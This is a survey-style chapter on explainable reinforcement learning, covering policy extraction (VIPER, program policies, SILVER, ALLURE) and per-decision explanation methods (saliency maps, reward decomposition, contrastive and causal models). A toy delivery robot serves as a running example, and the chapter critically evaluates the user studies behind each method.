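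The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes James Woodward's account of explanation, which builds on this idea. In his account, an explanation needs a true generalisation linking a cause to an effect, and the actual value of the cause. Together they must show how the effect would have differed if the cause had been different. Woodward calls questions of this kind "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The generalisation must hold when somebody *intervenes*, meaning that they change the cause in a way that can alter the effect only through that cause. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but using a second light to lengthen the shadow doesn't change the pole. Unlike the warning lamp, the robot's sign passes this test.

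Woodward's account also treats an explanation as better when its generalisation holds over a wider range of interventions. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, but only until it breaks. For the robot, "always take the short route" holds only for signs below 0.4. "It weighs 4 steps saved against a 10-point slip" holds for every sign, and replacing the 10 with 20 gives the correct switching point for a robot trained under the higher penalty.

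### If the predictions are always right, is anything left to explain?

A sceptic could use Woodward's account to argue against distinguishing between explaining a policy and predicting it. If explaining a policy means saying correctly how its decisions would change under interventions, then an account that predicts those decisions correctly under *every* intervention seems to leave nothing more to explain.

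Whether people can tell which explanation of a policy is true can depend on whether they can change the network itself or only its inputs. Suppose robot A's network computes the value of each route, 16 − 10p and 12, and picks the higher, while robot B's network only checks whether the sign reads less than 0.4 and computes no values. The two robots take the same route for every sign, so no experiment with the sign could tell them apart. Yet "it weighs the steps saved against the risk of slipping" is true of A and false of B. To find the difference, an engineer has to change something inside the networks. Replacing the 12 in A's network with 7 moves its switching point to 0.9, like that of the robot that wasted steps, but B's network has no such number to replace.

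This is the difference between *behavioural* faithfulness, which people judge from inputs and outputs, and *mechanistic* faithfulness, which they judge by intervening on the computation. Similarly, a clinical trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how it works.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, apply the distinction to driving systems that write out their reasoning before they steer. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road, and the system writes that the next lane is clear and that it will change lanes. If researchers remove the tree from the camera image, both the text and the steering should change. But both could also change if the steering depended directly on the image and not on the text. A stricter test is to keep the image the same and overwrite the written decision, for instance replacing "keep to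 the lane" with "turn right". If the text determines the steering, the planned path should turn right. Foutter and colleagues prove that, on their definitions, a mechanistically faithful system always produces consistent text and actions, but consistency does not guarantee faithfulness, because the system may choose its actions without using its text.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when researchers can use an open language model, whose weights are public, as a surrogate to explain a closed one. It separates agreement in the models' outputs from agreement in how they compute those outputs and in which parts of the input they rely on. Matching outputs or mechanisms did not guarantee that the models relied on the same parts of the input. The paper recommends checking a surrogate for the kind of agreement that its intended use requires. This advice also makes sense for surrogates of policies.

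An explanation for people has to be short enough for them to grasp, as well as predict correctly. This is true even if "every intervention" includes changes inside the network, as the sceptic might say it was always meant to. An account that passed all those tests too would describe the mechanism, but an exact copy of the network would also pass them, because anyone could make the same change to the copy and see what the original would do. A copy of DeepCubeA would predict the original perfectly without helping anyone understand the cube better.

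Philosophers disagree about how much a short explanation may leave out. Some, such as Carl Craver, hold that an explanation of a mechanism improves with every relevant detail, while critics reply that omitting details can sometimes improve it. Michael Strevens proposes removing whatever makes no difference to what is being explained. For example, the exact path of a rock affects how a window shatters but usually not whether it does. By this standard, an explanation of robot A's choice of route can leave out almost all of the network's weights but must include the 4 points saved and the 10 points lost.

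It is hard to find out which details make no difference, and a high fidelity score is a poor guide. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple surrogates to neural networks that predict quantities. Some surrogates followed a network closely but missed what made it better than simpler models. In several cases they predicted the data less well than a linear model trained on the data directly. These networks were not policies, but the result matters for anyone who hopes to learn from a machine, because everything new in a network may lie in the few cases where the surrogate doesn't match it. The result also shows that describing a network and describing its task are separate aims. The explanation "It weighs the steps saved against the risk of slipping" is false of robot B, but a person who learned it from B would still know why 0.4 is the right place to switch.

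The sceptic is right in one case, where an account is short enough to grasp and predicts correctly under changes to both the situation and the network, so a further explanation would add nothing. Few accounts of learned policies have been held to that standard. Even Foutter and colleagues, who define mechanistic faithfulness by intervention, consider it generally impractical to train for directly and reward their driving system for consistency instead.

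## Rewriting a policy as rules or a program

A direct way to make a policy readable is to write it as a decision tree, a short program or a set of logical rules, which people can follow step by step. Some researchers train a network first and then copy its behavior into one of these forms, while others look for a readable policy from the start.

### VIPER

The simplest way to copy a network is to record what it does and fit a decision tree to the record. This often goes wrong once the tree acts by itself. If it mistakenly sends the robot down the short route when the sign at the fork reads 0.7, the robot ends up in a situation the record doesn't cover, which can lead the tree to make more mistakes.

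VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, lets the tree practise while the network acts as its teacher:

1. The teacher plays several episodes, and VIPER records every state together with the teacher's action.
2. VIPER fits a decision tree to the record.
3. The tree plays several episodes itself and reaches new states, some of them by mistake.
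4. VIPER looks up what the teacher would have done in each of these states and adds the answers to the record.
5. VIPER fits a new tree to the whole record and goes back to step 3. After a set number of rounds (80 for the video game Pong), it keeps the tree that does best in testing.

An older method called DAgger already worked roughly like this. VIPER adds a weight for each state:

w(s) = V(s) − min<sub>a</sub> Q(s, a)

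V(s) is the teacher's expected return from state s, and the second term is its expected return after the worst available action. The weight is therefore the largest drop in expected return that a single mistake in that state could cause. When VIPER fits a tree, it draws states from the record in proportion to their weights.

When the sign at the fork reads 0.2, the short route is worth 14 and the long one 12, so the weight is 2. At 0.39, the routes are worth 12.1 and 12, so the weight is 0.1. If both signs are equally common in the record, VIPER uses the 0.2 sign 20 times as often as the 0.39 sign. A tree that switches routes at 0.38 instead of 0.4 loses almost nothing, so VIPER doesn't add questions to make the switching point exact.

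Bastani and colleagues also prove that counting matching actions can favour the wrong policy. In their example, an agent walks along a corridor with a reward at the right-hand end and a slightly larger one behind a door near the left-hand end. The teacher walks left and goes through the door. The policy "always go left" agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the door, so it walks past the door and earns nothing. "Always go right" disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward. The first policy has higher fidelity, but VIPER's weights favour the second. VIPER's choice is clearly better for someone who wants a good agent, though "always go right" would be a terrible description of the teacher.

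### The price of a small tree

Bastani and colleagues report how large their trees had to be. A node is either a question or a final action.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 31 | 0 | 21 |
| Atari Pong | 127 | 20 | 21 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

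A decision tree with a single question can balance the pole. In Atari Pong, a tree that gets a perfect score of 21 needs six times as many nodes as one that scores 20. DAgger, which doesn't use the weights, needs 7,967 nodes for a perfect score. The tree for the running robot has almost 10,000 nodes and still scores 4% lower than the network.

People can use a large tree to explain single decisions. The Pong trees were at most 16 questions deep, so a patient reader can trace why the paddle moved up at a given moment. But a tree with 769 nodes is too large for a person to understand the whole policy, let alone one with 9,757.

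Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER mainly to produce policies they could prove things about, rather than policies people could read, and trees suit that purpose well. For simplified Pong, they used a program that searches for any situation in which the tree would lose. It found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss. They added one question at the top of the tree and then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network and the tree both had perfect scores in ordinary play, but the network did not have this fault, so anyone studying the tree to find the network's weaknesses would have been misled.

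Better algorithms can shrink trees somewhat. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and return. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out a more basic problem, that a copied tree performs poorly whenever trees are a bad fit for the teacher's policy. Suppose the sign at the fork also showed the penalty for a slip, c. The robot should then take the short route whenever c × p is less than 4. This rule fits on one line, but an ordinary tree compares one input at a time with a fixed number. It can only approximate the curve c × p = 4 with a staircase, and each added stair requires another question.

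### Policies written as programs

A program can contain the formula c × p < 4 directly. If the agent runs that program instead of a network, the program is an exact description of its policy.

Good programs are hard to find. Training can improve a network through millions of small changes to its weights, whereas changing one question in a tree or one line in a program can change the behaviour abruptly. Bastani and colleagues tried an older method that trains a tree directly on the pole-balancing task. After 200,000 practice runs, it reached a return of only 104.3 out of 200. It missed a perfect tree with just three nodes, which VIPER found by training a network first. This suggests that the network's advantage on this task was that it is easier to train, and that the solution it learned was simple.

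Researchers can make the search easier by designing a small programming language for the task, but a policy can then use only what the language allows. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents ProRL, which writes programs for scheduling problems. It first translates the raw state into concepts that people understand, and each condition in the program is a weighted sum of these concepts. The trade-off is the same as with trees. The paper proves that deeper programs can be stronger, but they are also longer, and the researchers capped the depth at 4, noting that "large programs are hard for humans to understand".

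Language models have made hand-designed languages less necessary, because they can write policies in ordinary Python. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) credits Code as Policies with establishing this approach for robots, and lists successors that generate code from videos or coordinate several robots. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a similar overview that includes strategies for repeated social dilemmas, in which researchers can compare cooperative and hostile programs. Kuang, Rong and colleagues applied the idea to Atari games in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025). A language model writes a Python program that takes the current observation and returns an action. The program plays, and the model revises it using a record of what happened and written feedback. These programs were competitive with deep reinforcement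 learning and needed far less practice in the game.

Language models are less good at choosing the numbers in a program. According to *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), earlier systems used whatever numbers the model wrote, which often gave poor results. The paper's method adds a step that tunes the numbers by trying variations. For the delivery robot, a model might write "take the short route if p is below 0.5", which has the right form but loses up to one point of return when the sign reads between 0.4 and 0.5. Tuning would lower the threshold to 0.4.

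Kuang and colleagues call their programs human-readable by design. The format is readable, but a long Python program can be as hard to understand as a large decision tree. People may also learn little from these programs, because the language model that writes them was probably trained on a lot of text about Atari games and may restate what players already know. A network that learned from rewards alone is more likely to contain something new, but someone would still have to extract it.

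### SILVER and ReShap

SILVER, which Peilang Li, Umer Siddique and Yongcan Cao introduced in 2025, tries to do this using *Shapley values*. In game theory, these divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the policy's inputs. The calculation reveals the inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected action, and averages the result over every possible order.

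Shapley values can give credit to inputs that the policy ignores. If the robot had a sensor for the warning lamp, which lights up when the sign reads 0.4 or more, the lamp could get credit even if the network ignored it. If all 101 sign readings are equally common, someone who knows neither input should expect the long route about 60% of the time. When the sign reads 0.7, knowing either the reading or that the lamp is lit raises this to 100%. Averaged over the two orders in which the inputs can be revealed, each gets about 20 percentage points of credit. This happens when the calculation fills in hidden inputs from states that the policy actually visits, as SILVER's successors do. The alternative, combining inputs at random, produces impossible states, such as a lit lamp next to a sign reading 0.1.

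The original SILVER handled simple tasks with two actions. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. A network compresses each screen into 16 numbers, called features, and the method computes the Shapley values of these features for states from 1,000 episodes. It then sorts the states into clusters, one per action in the game. For each pair of clusters, it picks a state whose Shapley values lie about equally far from both centres, on the assumption that the policy switches between actions near there. This gives 36 pairs for Ms. Pac-Man (9 actions) and 153 for Road Runner (18 actions). Finally, the researchers look up which action the policy takes in each of these border states and fit a decision tree or a regression to the results.

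SILVER and VIPER therefore rely on almost opposite states. For the delivery robot, SILVER would select signs close to 0.4, which VIPER almost ignores. SILVER's choice suits finding where a policy switches actions, and VIPER's suits preserving the return. But 36 states are very few for describing a game of Ms. Pac-Man, and the results were uneven. One logistic regression matched a Ms. Pac-Man agent in 82.9% of states but played badly. A decision tree matched a Road Runner agent in only 54.7% of states yet scored higher than the agent.

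ReShap, the 2026 successor by Qian and colleagues, drops the border states and fits its surrogates to every state the agent visited. It still computes Shapley values, but only as a commentary on which features mattered. What remains is close to the first two steps of VIPER, without the practice or the weights. In the Atari games, this was enough for the trees to keep nearly all of the return:

| Game and agent's training method | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
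|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |

Each figure is the surrogate's return as a share of the agent's. PPO and DQN are two common training algorithms. Linear regression fails because it treats action numbers as quantities. If actions 2 and 10 seem about equally likely, it may output action 6, which is unrelated to either. In the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, such errors build up until the lander crashes.

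Qian and colleagues measured return and fidelity with the full trees, but they cut the printed trees off after three levels of questions to keep them legible. The high scores therefore don't show how well the printed trees play or how closely they match the agent.

Even the short trees are of limited use in the Atari games, because the 16 features have no names. One path through the Ms. Pac-Man tree selects action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97, and feature 11 is at most 20.08. When the researchers used a language model to put this path into plain words, its explanation only restated that feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs. The Lunar Lander tree is easier to understand because its inputs are physical quantities. Its first split, for example, tests whether the craft is descending faster than a certain speed. Qian and colleagues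 acknowledge the problem of unnamed features and hope that models trained on both images and text will supply meaningful ones.

Nameless features also make the human studies hard to interpret. For the 2026 version of SILVER, Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning and gave them the decision tree and four situations from Ms. Pac-Man. The participants were timed as they worked out which action the tree would choose, and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The task cannot support Qian and Zhao's conclusion that their approach substantially improves people's understanding of the agent, because participants could answer without any idea of what Ms. Pac-Man was doing. They had to check, for instance, whether 8,493.9 is less than 14,173.3. The study also had no comparison group that tried to predict the agent's actions without the tree.

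Another problem with the 50-person study of ReShap is that participants seem to have worked with the earlier paper's tree, so their answers provide little evidence about the new method. The study's four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, which are the features in that tree. The tree printed in the ReShap paper begins with feature 13, for which the questions give no value.

### ALLURE and the white cross

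The pieces, colours and faces of a Rubik's Cube all have names, so it does not have this problem. *Designing Children's New Learning Partner* (Agostinelli, Mavalankar and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned version of DeepCubeA that would use these names to teach children. It would work through a series of subgoals and choose between short sequences of turns by checking conditions, such as whether the first layer is complete. The project became ALLURE, a teaching system with an on-screen cube and a chatbot.

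*ALLURE*, by Lakkaraju, Hassan and colleagues, demonstrates the approach on the white cross, the usual first step for beginners solving a Rubik's Cube, in which the four white edge pieces surround the white centre. The system finds its strategy with *inductive logic programming*, which learns short logical rules from examples and background knowledge, here including common-sense facts such as that a sticker cannot be in two places at once. The procedure, described by Vancore and colleagues, works backwards from the finished cross. DeepCubeA solves the cross from many configurations, and the system groups those that need the same turns, treating mirror images and rotations as equivalent. For the group closest to the goal, it looks for a rule that is true of every configuration in the group and false of the others. That group then becomes a new subgoal, and the process repeats until the rules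 cover every starting point.

The result is a map of subgoals joined by sequences of turns. In one of Lakkaraju and colleagues' examples, only the white-and-orange edge piece is out of place, and four turns (bottom, front, right, front) complete the cross. The chatbot uses templates to turn the rules into sentences. Unlike DeepCubeA's lists of turns, each rule includes a condition for when to use it, so a learner can apply it to another cube that meets the condition. The rules describe a new strategy built from worked examples that DeepCubeA's network supplied, but they don't explain how the network estimates distances.

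The white cross is also a small part of the puzzle. The four white edge pieces can be arranged in 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 2<sup>4</sup> = 190,080 ways. Once they are in place, the rest of the cube still has about 230 trillion possible configurations, which ALLURE's rules don't cover.

Work by the same group on smaller puzzles suggests that extending the rules would be hard. For the 27-state Towers of Hanoi, Agostinelli and colleagues obtained a map with 15 subgoals and compressed it to three rules about where the largest disc is, which is close to an ideal explanation. Panta and colleagues then looked for rules for the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with 181,440 states. The rules were meant to estimate how far a position is from the solution, as DeepCubeA's network does for the cube. In one setting, the program accumulated about 6,000 new rules but still could not describe positions more than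 21 moves from the solution, although the hardest are 31 moves away. Its estimates were no more accurate overall than always guessing the average. With a search program to help, the rules solved 90% of the test puzzles, but 6,000 rules are too many for a person to learn the puzzle from.

The group has also used logic to give goals to a network. In *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming*, Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal let people write a goal for the cube as logical rules, and a single trained network and a search program then look for a way to reach it. People can test an idea for a subgoal without retraining anything, which is useful for the exchange of plans that Agostinelli proposed, but the method doesn't reveal what the network has learned.

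The project has published little about whether ALLURE helps people learn. The 2021 design included tests of 20 students before and after they used the system. *AI-Driven User Interface Design for Solving a Rubik's Cube* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reported a usability test with ten users. In the largest study, a pilot by Vancore and colleagues, 31 university students worked on the white cross for 30 minutes to 2 hours. On average, they started about two of the main tasks and completed one, and they made 87% of their moves outside the guided activities.

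Before and after the session, the students took a test of mental rotation, which involves recognising a drawing of an object from another angle. The average score rose from 58% to 63%, but there was no control group, and people often do better on a second attempt. Students who spent more of their moves on the guided tasks improved more, but the students chose how to use the system, so these students may have differed from the others to begin with. Vancore and colleagues did not test whether the students could make a white cross without ALLURE's help.

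## Giving reasons for a single decision

Many researchers leave the policy unchanged and explain only single decisions. They differ over what counts as a reason. It can be part of the input, part of the reward, a drawback of another action, a chain of causes in the environment, or something the agent expects to happen later. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that the field has no standard definition of an explanation and no standard way to evaluate one, so it helps to ask which question each method answers.

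The delivery robot can serve as a test case. When the sign at the fork reads 0.2, the robot takes the short route, which is worth 14, rather than the long one, which is worth 12.

### Which parts of the input mattered

A *saliency map* colours each part of the input according to how much the agent's decision depends on it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues made such maps for agents that play video games. Their program blurs a small patch of the screen, runs the network again, and measures how much the scores for the possible actions change. It repeats this for patches all over the screen. If blurring the ball changes the scores a lot, the ball appears bright on the map.

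The researchers tested the method on agents they had deliberately given a weakness. They trained some agents to copy an expert player and added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that gave away the expert's most likely action. Other agents got random hints. The two kinds looked alike when playing, but the saliency maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints. Thirty-one students watched a pair of these agents play Breakout and judged which had the more robust strategy. The share who correctly chose the agent with random hints was 35.5% without saliency maps and 58.1% with them.

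Saliency maps are well suited to checking whether an agent depends on something irrelevant, which is a fault whatever the rest of its strategy. They also helped diagnose agents that played badly. Some half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to follow the cleared corridors and ignore the ghosts, which led Greydanus and colleagues to notice that the agents lost no points when a ghost caught them.

Inferring a whole strategy from a saliency map is riskier. In Pong, the maps showed one agent relying mostly on the position of its own paddle, and hardly at all on the ball, just before it hit a winning shot. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that it had learned a fixed series of moves that beat one predictable opponent. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), which offers evidence that saliency maps can mislead, lists this conclusion among the claims that researchers had not tested by experiment.

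Another difficulty is deciding which change to measure. Measuring the change in the chosen action's value can highlight things that have no bearing on the choice. If someone takes the parcel away from the robot, the short route's value drops from 14 to −6, so the saliency map would highlight the parcel strongly. But the long route's value also drops by 20 points, from 12 to −8, and the robot still takes the short one. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that an action's value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is in that situation.

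Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method called SARFA to separate the two. It first converts the values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, â) = e<sup>Q(s, â)</sup> / Σ<sub>a</sub> e<sup>Q(s, a)</sup>

Here â is the chosen action. SARFA then changes one feature of the state and calculates Δp, the drop in the chosen action's share. The short route has a share of 0.88 with or without the parcel, so Δp is 0 for the parcel. Changing the sign from 0.2 to 0.7 cuts the share to 0.05, so Δp is 0.83 for the sign.

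A share can also fall because some other action has become more attractive. In one of the paper's chess positions, the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap the opponent's rook and queen. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move stronger, which lowers the share of the chosen move even though the pawn plays no part in the trap. SARFA therefore also measures how much the shares of the *other* actions change relative to one another. It expresses this as a divergence D, which is 0 if nothing changes, and combines the two measurements:

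K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The saliency S is low if either K or Δp is low, so the pawn gets a low score. The robot has only one other route, so D is 0 and K is 1, and the sign's saliency is 0.91.

Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles, some with a saliency map and some without. The players solved 56.7% of the puzzles without a map and 72.4% with a map made by SARFA. Maps made by two older methods seem to have hurt performance, with players solving 40.8% and 24.6%. (The paper's text describes the maps with the lowest score as marginally better than none, which contradicts its table.) But a map that highlights the pieces involved in the winning move hints at the solution, so the experiment shows that SARFA gives better hints without showing that the players understood the program.

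SARFA changes one feature at a time, so it can miss causes when any one of them is enough to produce the action. Suppose the fork had two identical signs, and the robot took the long route if either of them read 0.4 or more. With both at 0.7, changing only one would not change the route, so both would get a saliency of zero. In chess, SARFA removes pieces, so it also can't show that an empty square mattered.

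Even with a perfect map, the reader has to work out why the highlighted parts matter. In another of the paper's positions, the map highlights a white queen, a rook and several other pieces. The researchers explain that the queen is "overworked" because it has to guard both a pawn and the rook, which black can exploit. This explains the move well, but the explanation came from people who already knew the tactic.

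### Which parts of the reward mattered

The robot's reward has three parts, for steps, slips and the delivery. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train an agent to estimate a separate value for each part. At the fork, with the sign at 0.2, these would be:

| Part of the reward | Short route | Long route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
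| Steps | −4 | −8 | +4 |
| Slips | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Delivery | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 12 | +2 |

The last column is the explanation. The short route gains 4 points on steps and loses 2 on slips, so it scores 2 points higher overall. The delivery is worth the same on either route, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

This kind of explanation can show why an agent behaves in a way that looks irrational. The badly trained robot, which wastes 5 steps whenever it takes the long route, chooses the short route even with an 80% chance of slipping. Its table would show the short route losing 8 points on slips but gaining 9 on steps. An engineer who knows that the routes differ by only 4 steps would see at once that something goes wrong on the long route.

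Some agents have many kinds of reward. One that plays the video game Dota 2 has more than ten. To keep explanations short, Juozapaitis and colleagues add up all the disadvantages of the chosen action and then pick the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them. In the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, this showed that an agent close to the ground was firing its engine mainly because of the rewards for its speed and its distance from the landing pad. These are "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide training. The penalty for crashing, which should have mattered most at that moment, had hardly any influence.

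The parts are meaningful only if the training method is right. An earlier method trained each part as if that part alone controlled the agent. At the robot's fork, the value for steps would be based on the short route (−4) and the value for slips on the long one (0). With the delivery, they add up to 16, although neither route is worth more than 14. In a small grid game, an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until the game ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the game. The value for gold was based on collecting gold later, and the value for treasure on still taking the treasure, so waiting looked better than doing either.

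Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by updating every part for the same next action:

Q<sub>c</sub>(s, a) ← r<sub>c</sub> + γQ<sub>c</sub>(s′, a⁺)

Q<sub>c</sub> is the value for part c of the reward, r<sub>c</sub> is the reward just received for that part, γ is the discount factor, and s′ is the next state. The action a⁺ has the highest *total* value in s′, so it is the one the agent would take. They prove that, when the values fit in a table, this rule converges to the correct value for every part. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues extended the idea to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate side by side. They used it to find out why training fails.

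Reward decomposition shows which goals the agent traded off, but not which features of the situation affected its choice. The table gives the expected loss from slips as 2 points but does not include the sign. The method also needs a reward with meaningful parts to compare, which a chess program lacks if its only reward is 1 point for a win.

### Why this action and not another

A *contrastive* explanation compares an action with the alternative the questioner has in mind. The table of rewards already does this for single actions, but people may also want to compare longer plans. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. A user asks why the agent goes up and then right, rather than right until it hits a wall and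 then up.

One method explains a decision by comparing the agent's plan with an alternative the user proposes. It adds a bonus to the value of each action the user named, just large enough for the agent to prefer that action. The bonus shrinks with distance from the current situation, so the agent eventually returns to its own policy. The method then simulates both plans and translates the results into terms such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster". The explanation lists the consequences that only one of the plans has.

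For the robot, such a list might contain two consequences: the long route takes 4 extra steps, and the short one risks a slip. This is easy to follow, but it doesn't reveal how much each consequence counted in the decision. The researchers showed sample explanations to 82 people, who tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action. The study did not test whether the explanations helped.

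Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, supplement explanations with information about what the agent encountered in training. In their example, a user expects a robot to go up, but it goes down and takes a longer route. The explanation is that going up would take it close to some stairs. Saying that "down has a higher value" would be true but useless, whereas the user can act on the explanation about the stairs, for example by blocking them off.

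The explanation comes from extra models trained alongside the agent, one for each source of reward or penalty. Each model is trained as if reaching its source were rewarded, even if the source is a penalty, and estimates how strongly that source affects each state. A high score for the stairs therefore means that an agent heading for them could get there quickly, not that this robot is likely to fall. The wording of the example explanation, which includes "I fear falling down the stairs", can also mislead, because the model produces only a number.

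An explanation that compares an action with an alternative is supposed to be shorter, because it can leave out everything the two have in common. It is doubtful that this helps in practice. In the user study reported in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), people often preferred complete explanations and never did worse with them, at least when the explanations were of reasonable size.

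A *counterfactual state* shows what would have to change for the agent to act differently. Alabdulkarim and colleagues credit Olson and colleagues with a method that shows the smallest such change. With the sign at 0.2, the smallest change that sends the robot down the long route is to raise the reading to 0.4. Unlike a saliency map, this shows the point at which the robot switches routes, but it doesn't explain why the switch happens at 0.4. In a game with thousands of pixels, the smallest change may also be a scatter of dots that means nothing to a person.

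### What causes what in the environment

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, explain an agent's actions by their effects. Their *action influence model* is a graph in which each point is a quantity in the environment and each arrow is a causal link, labelled with the action that activates it. Their main example is an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Workers make it possible to build supply depots and barracks, which affect how many units the agent has. The number of units then affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys.

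The researchers draw the graph by hand. While the agent trains, a program uses records of its play to estimate the strength of each link, for example how the number of depots changes when the agent builds one. The finished model can answer two kinds of question:

- **Why did the agent do this?** The program follows the arrows from the action to the quantities that earn rewards. It reports the first and last links of the chain and leaves out the middle.
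- **Why didn't it do that instead?** The program traces the chains for both actions and reports where they differ. In the paper's example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks. The agent has one depot, and the model calculates that three would be best. The answer is that the agent needs more depots in order to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

To test whether this helps, Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people into four equal groups. Everyone watched clips of the StarCraft II agent, and three of the groups could ask questions about its actions. All the participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

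| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Only the quantities that an action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People made significantly better predictions with the causal explanations than with no explanation or the list of quantities. The gain was modest, a little over one extra correct prediction out of eight. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, but the averages hardly changed when that answer earned no points. The more detailed version did not do significantly better than no explanation, and none of the explanations significantly changed how much people trusted the agent.

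The graph describes how the game works but shows little about how the network decides. If the robot's makers drew a graph linking the short route to fewer steps and more slips, the explanations drawn from it would be the same for a robot that weighs steps against slips and for one that only checks whether the sign reads less than 0.4. Madumal and colleagues did test whether their models could predict agents' actions. The best version was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 56.9% for a simulated walking robot.

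Drawing the graph by hand also requires people to know the causes already, which is a serious drawback for anyone hoping to learn something new. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns the graph from recorded play instead. For each pair of quantities, such as the number of barracks and the number of soldiers, the program fits a statistical model that uses the first and all the others to predict how the second will change. It then uses the model to estimate the effect of raising the first while holding the others fixed. If at least 97.5% of the estimates point in the same direction, it draws an arrow.

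Experts still have to choose the quantities. For MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game, they chose the number of units of each type on each side. The method assumes the list includes everything relevant, and a missing item can produce a false arrow. If the delivery robot's makers listed the warning lamp beside the fork but forgot the sign, the program would probably draw an arrow from the lamp to the choice of route, though the robot cannot see the lamp.

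The learned graphs predicted actions fairly well. In MicroRTS they were right 86.0% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. In the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, the tree did better, at 94.1% to the graphs' 91.4%. These figures cover only situations where the graph contained a cause for the action, so they don't show how often it lacked one.

Zhang and colleagues also asked eight experienced players of strategy games to predict what would happen next. All eight answers were correct with the causal graphs, compared with four out of eight when the players could look at earlier moments of the game and a ranking of important quantities. The result is encouraging, but the test was far too small to settle anything, and the researchers call it exploratory. A graph in which two types of unit each reduced the other confused one player, and the experimenter had to explain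 that it meant the agent had to choose which of them to build. Zhang and colleagues also say that the graphs are surrogates for the agent's behaviour and don't recover its internal reasoning.

### What the agent expects to happen

A value is a forecast of all future rewards squeezed into one number. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, spread it out again over time. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. Each step of delay shrinks a reward by 5%. The two values, 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, look similar and give no hint of the difference. Their method produces a list for each direction:

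- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

The lists show that both paths lead to the same 4 points, but the coins arrive sooner, so the drone flies down.

To make such lists, the network needs a separate output for each of the next N rewards and one more for all later rewards. During training, the forecast for two steps ahead learns from the next state's forecast for one step ahead, and so on. The researchers retrained existing agents for three Atari games this way, and the new agents scored close to the originals. However, the forecasts describe the retrained agent, which may not make decisions in quite the same way as the original.

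Each entry in the list is an average, which can hide a risk. Suppose the robot can slip only on the second step of the short route. With the sign at 0.2, its forecast for that route would be −1, −3, −1, +19. On the second step, the robot would lose 1 point in four cases out of five and 11 points in the fifth, but never 3. The list also doesn't show what causes the loss, only when it comes.

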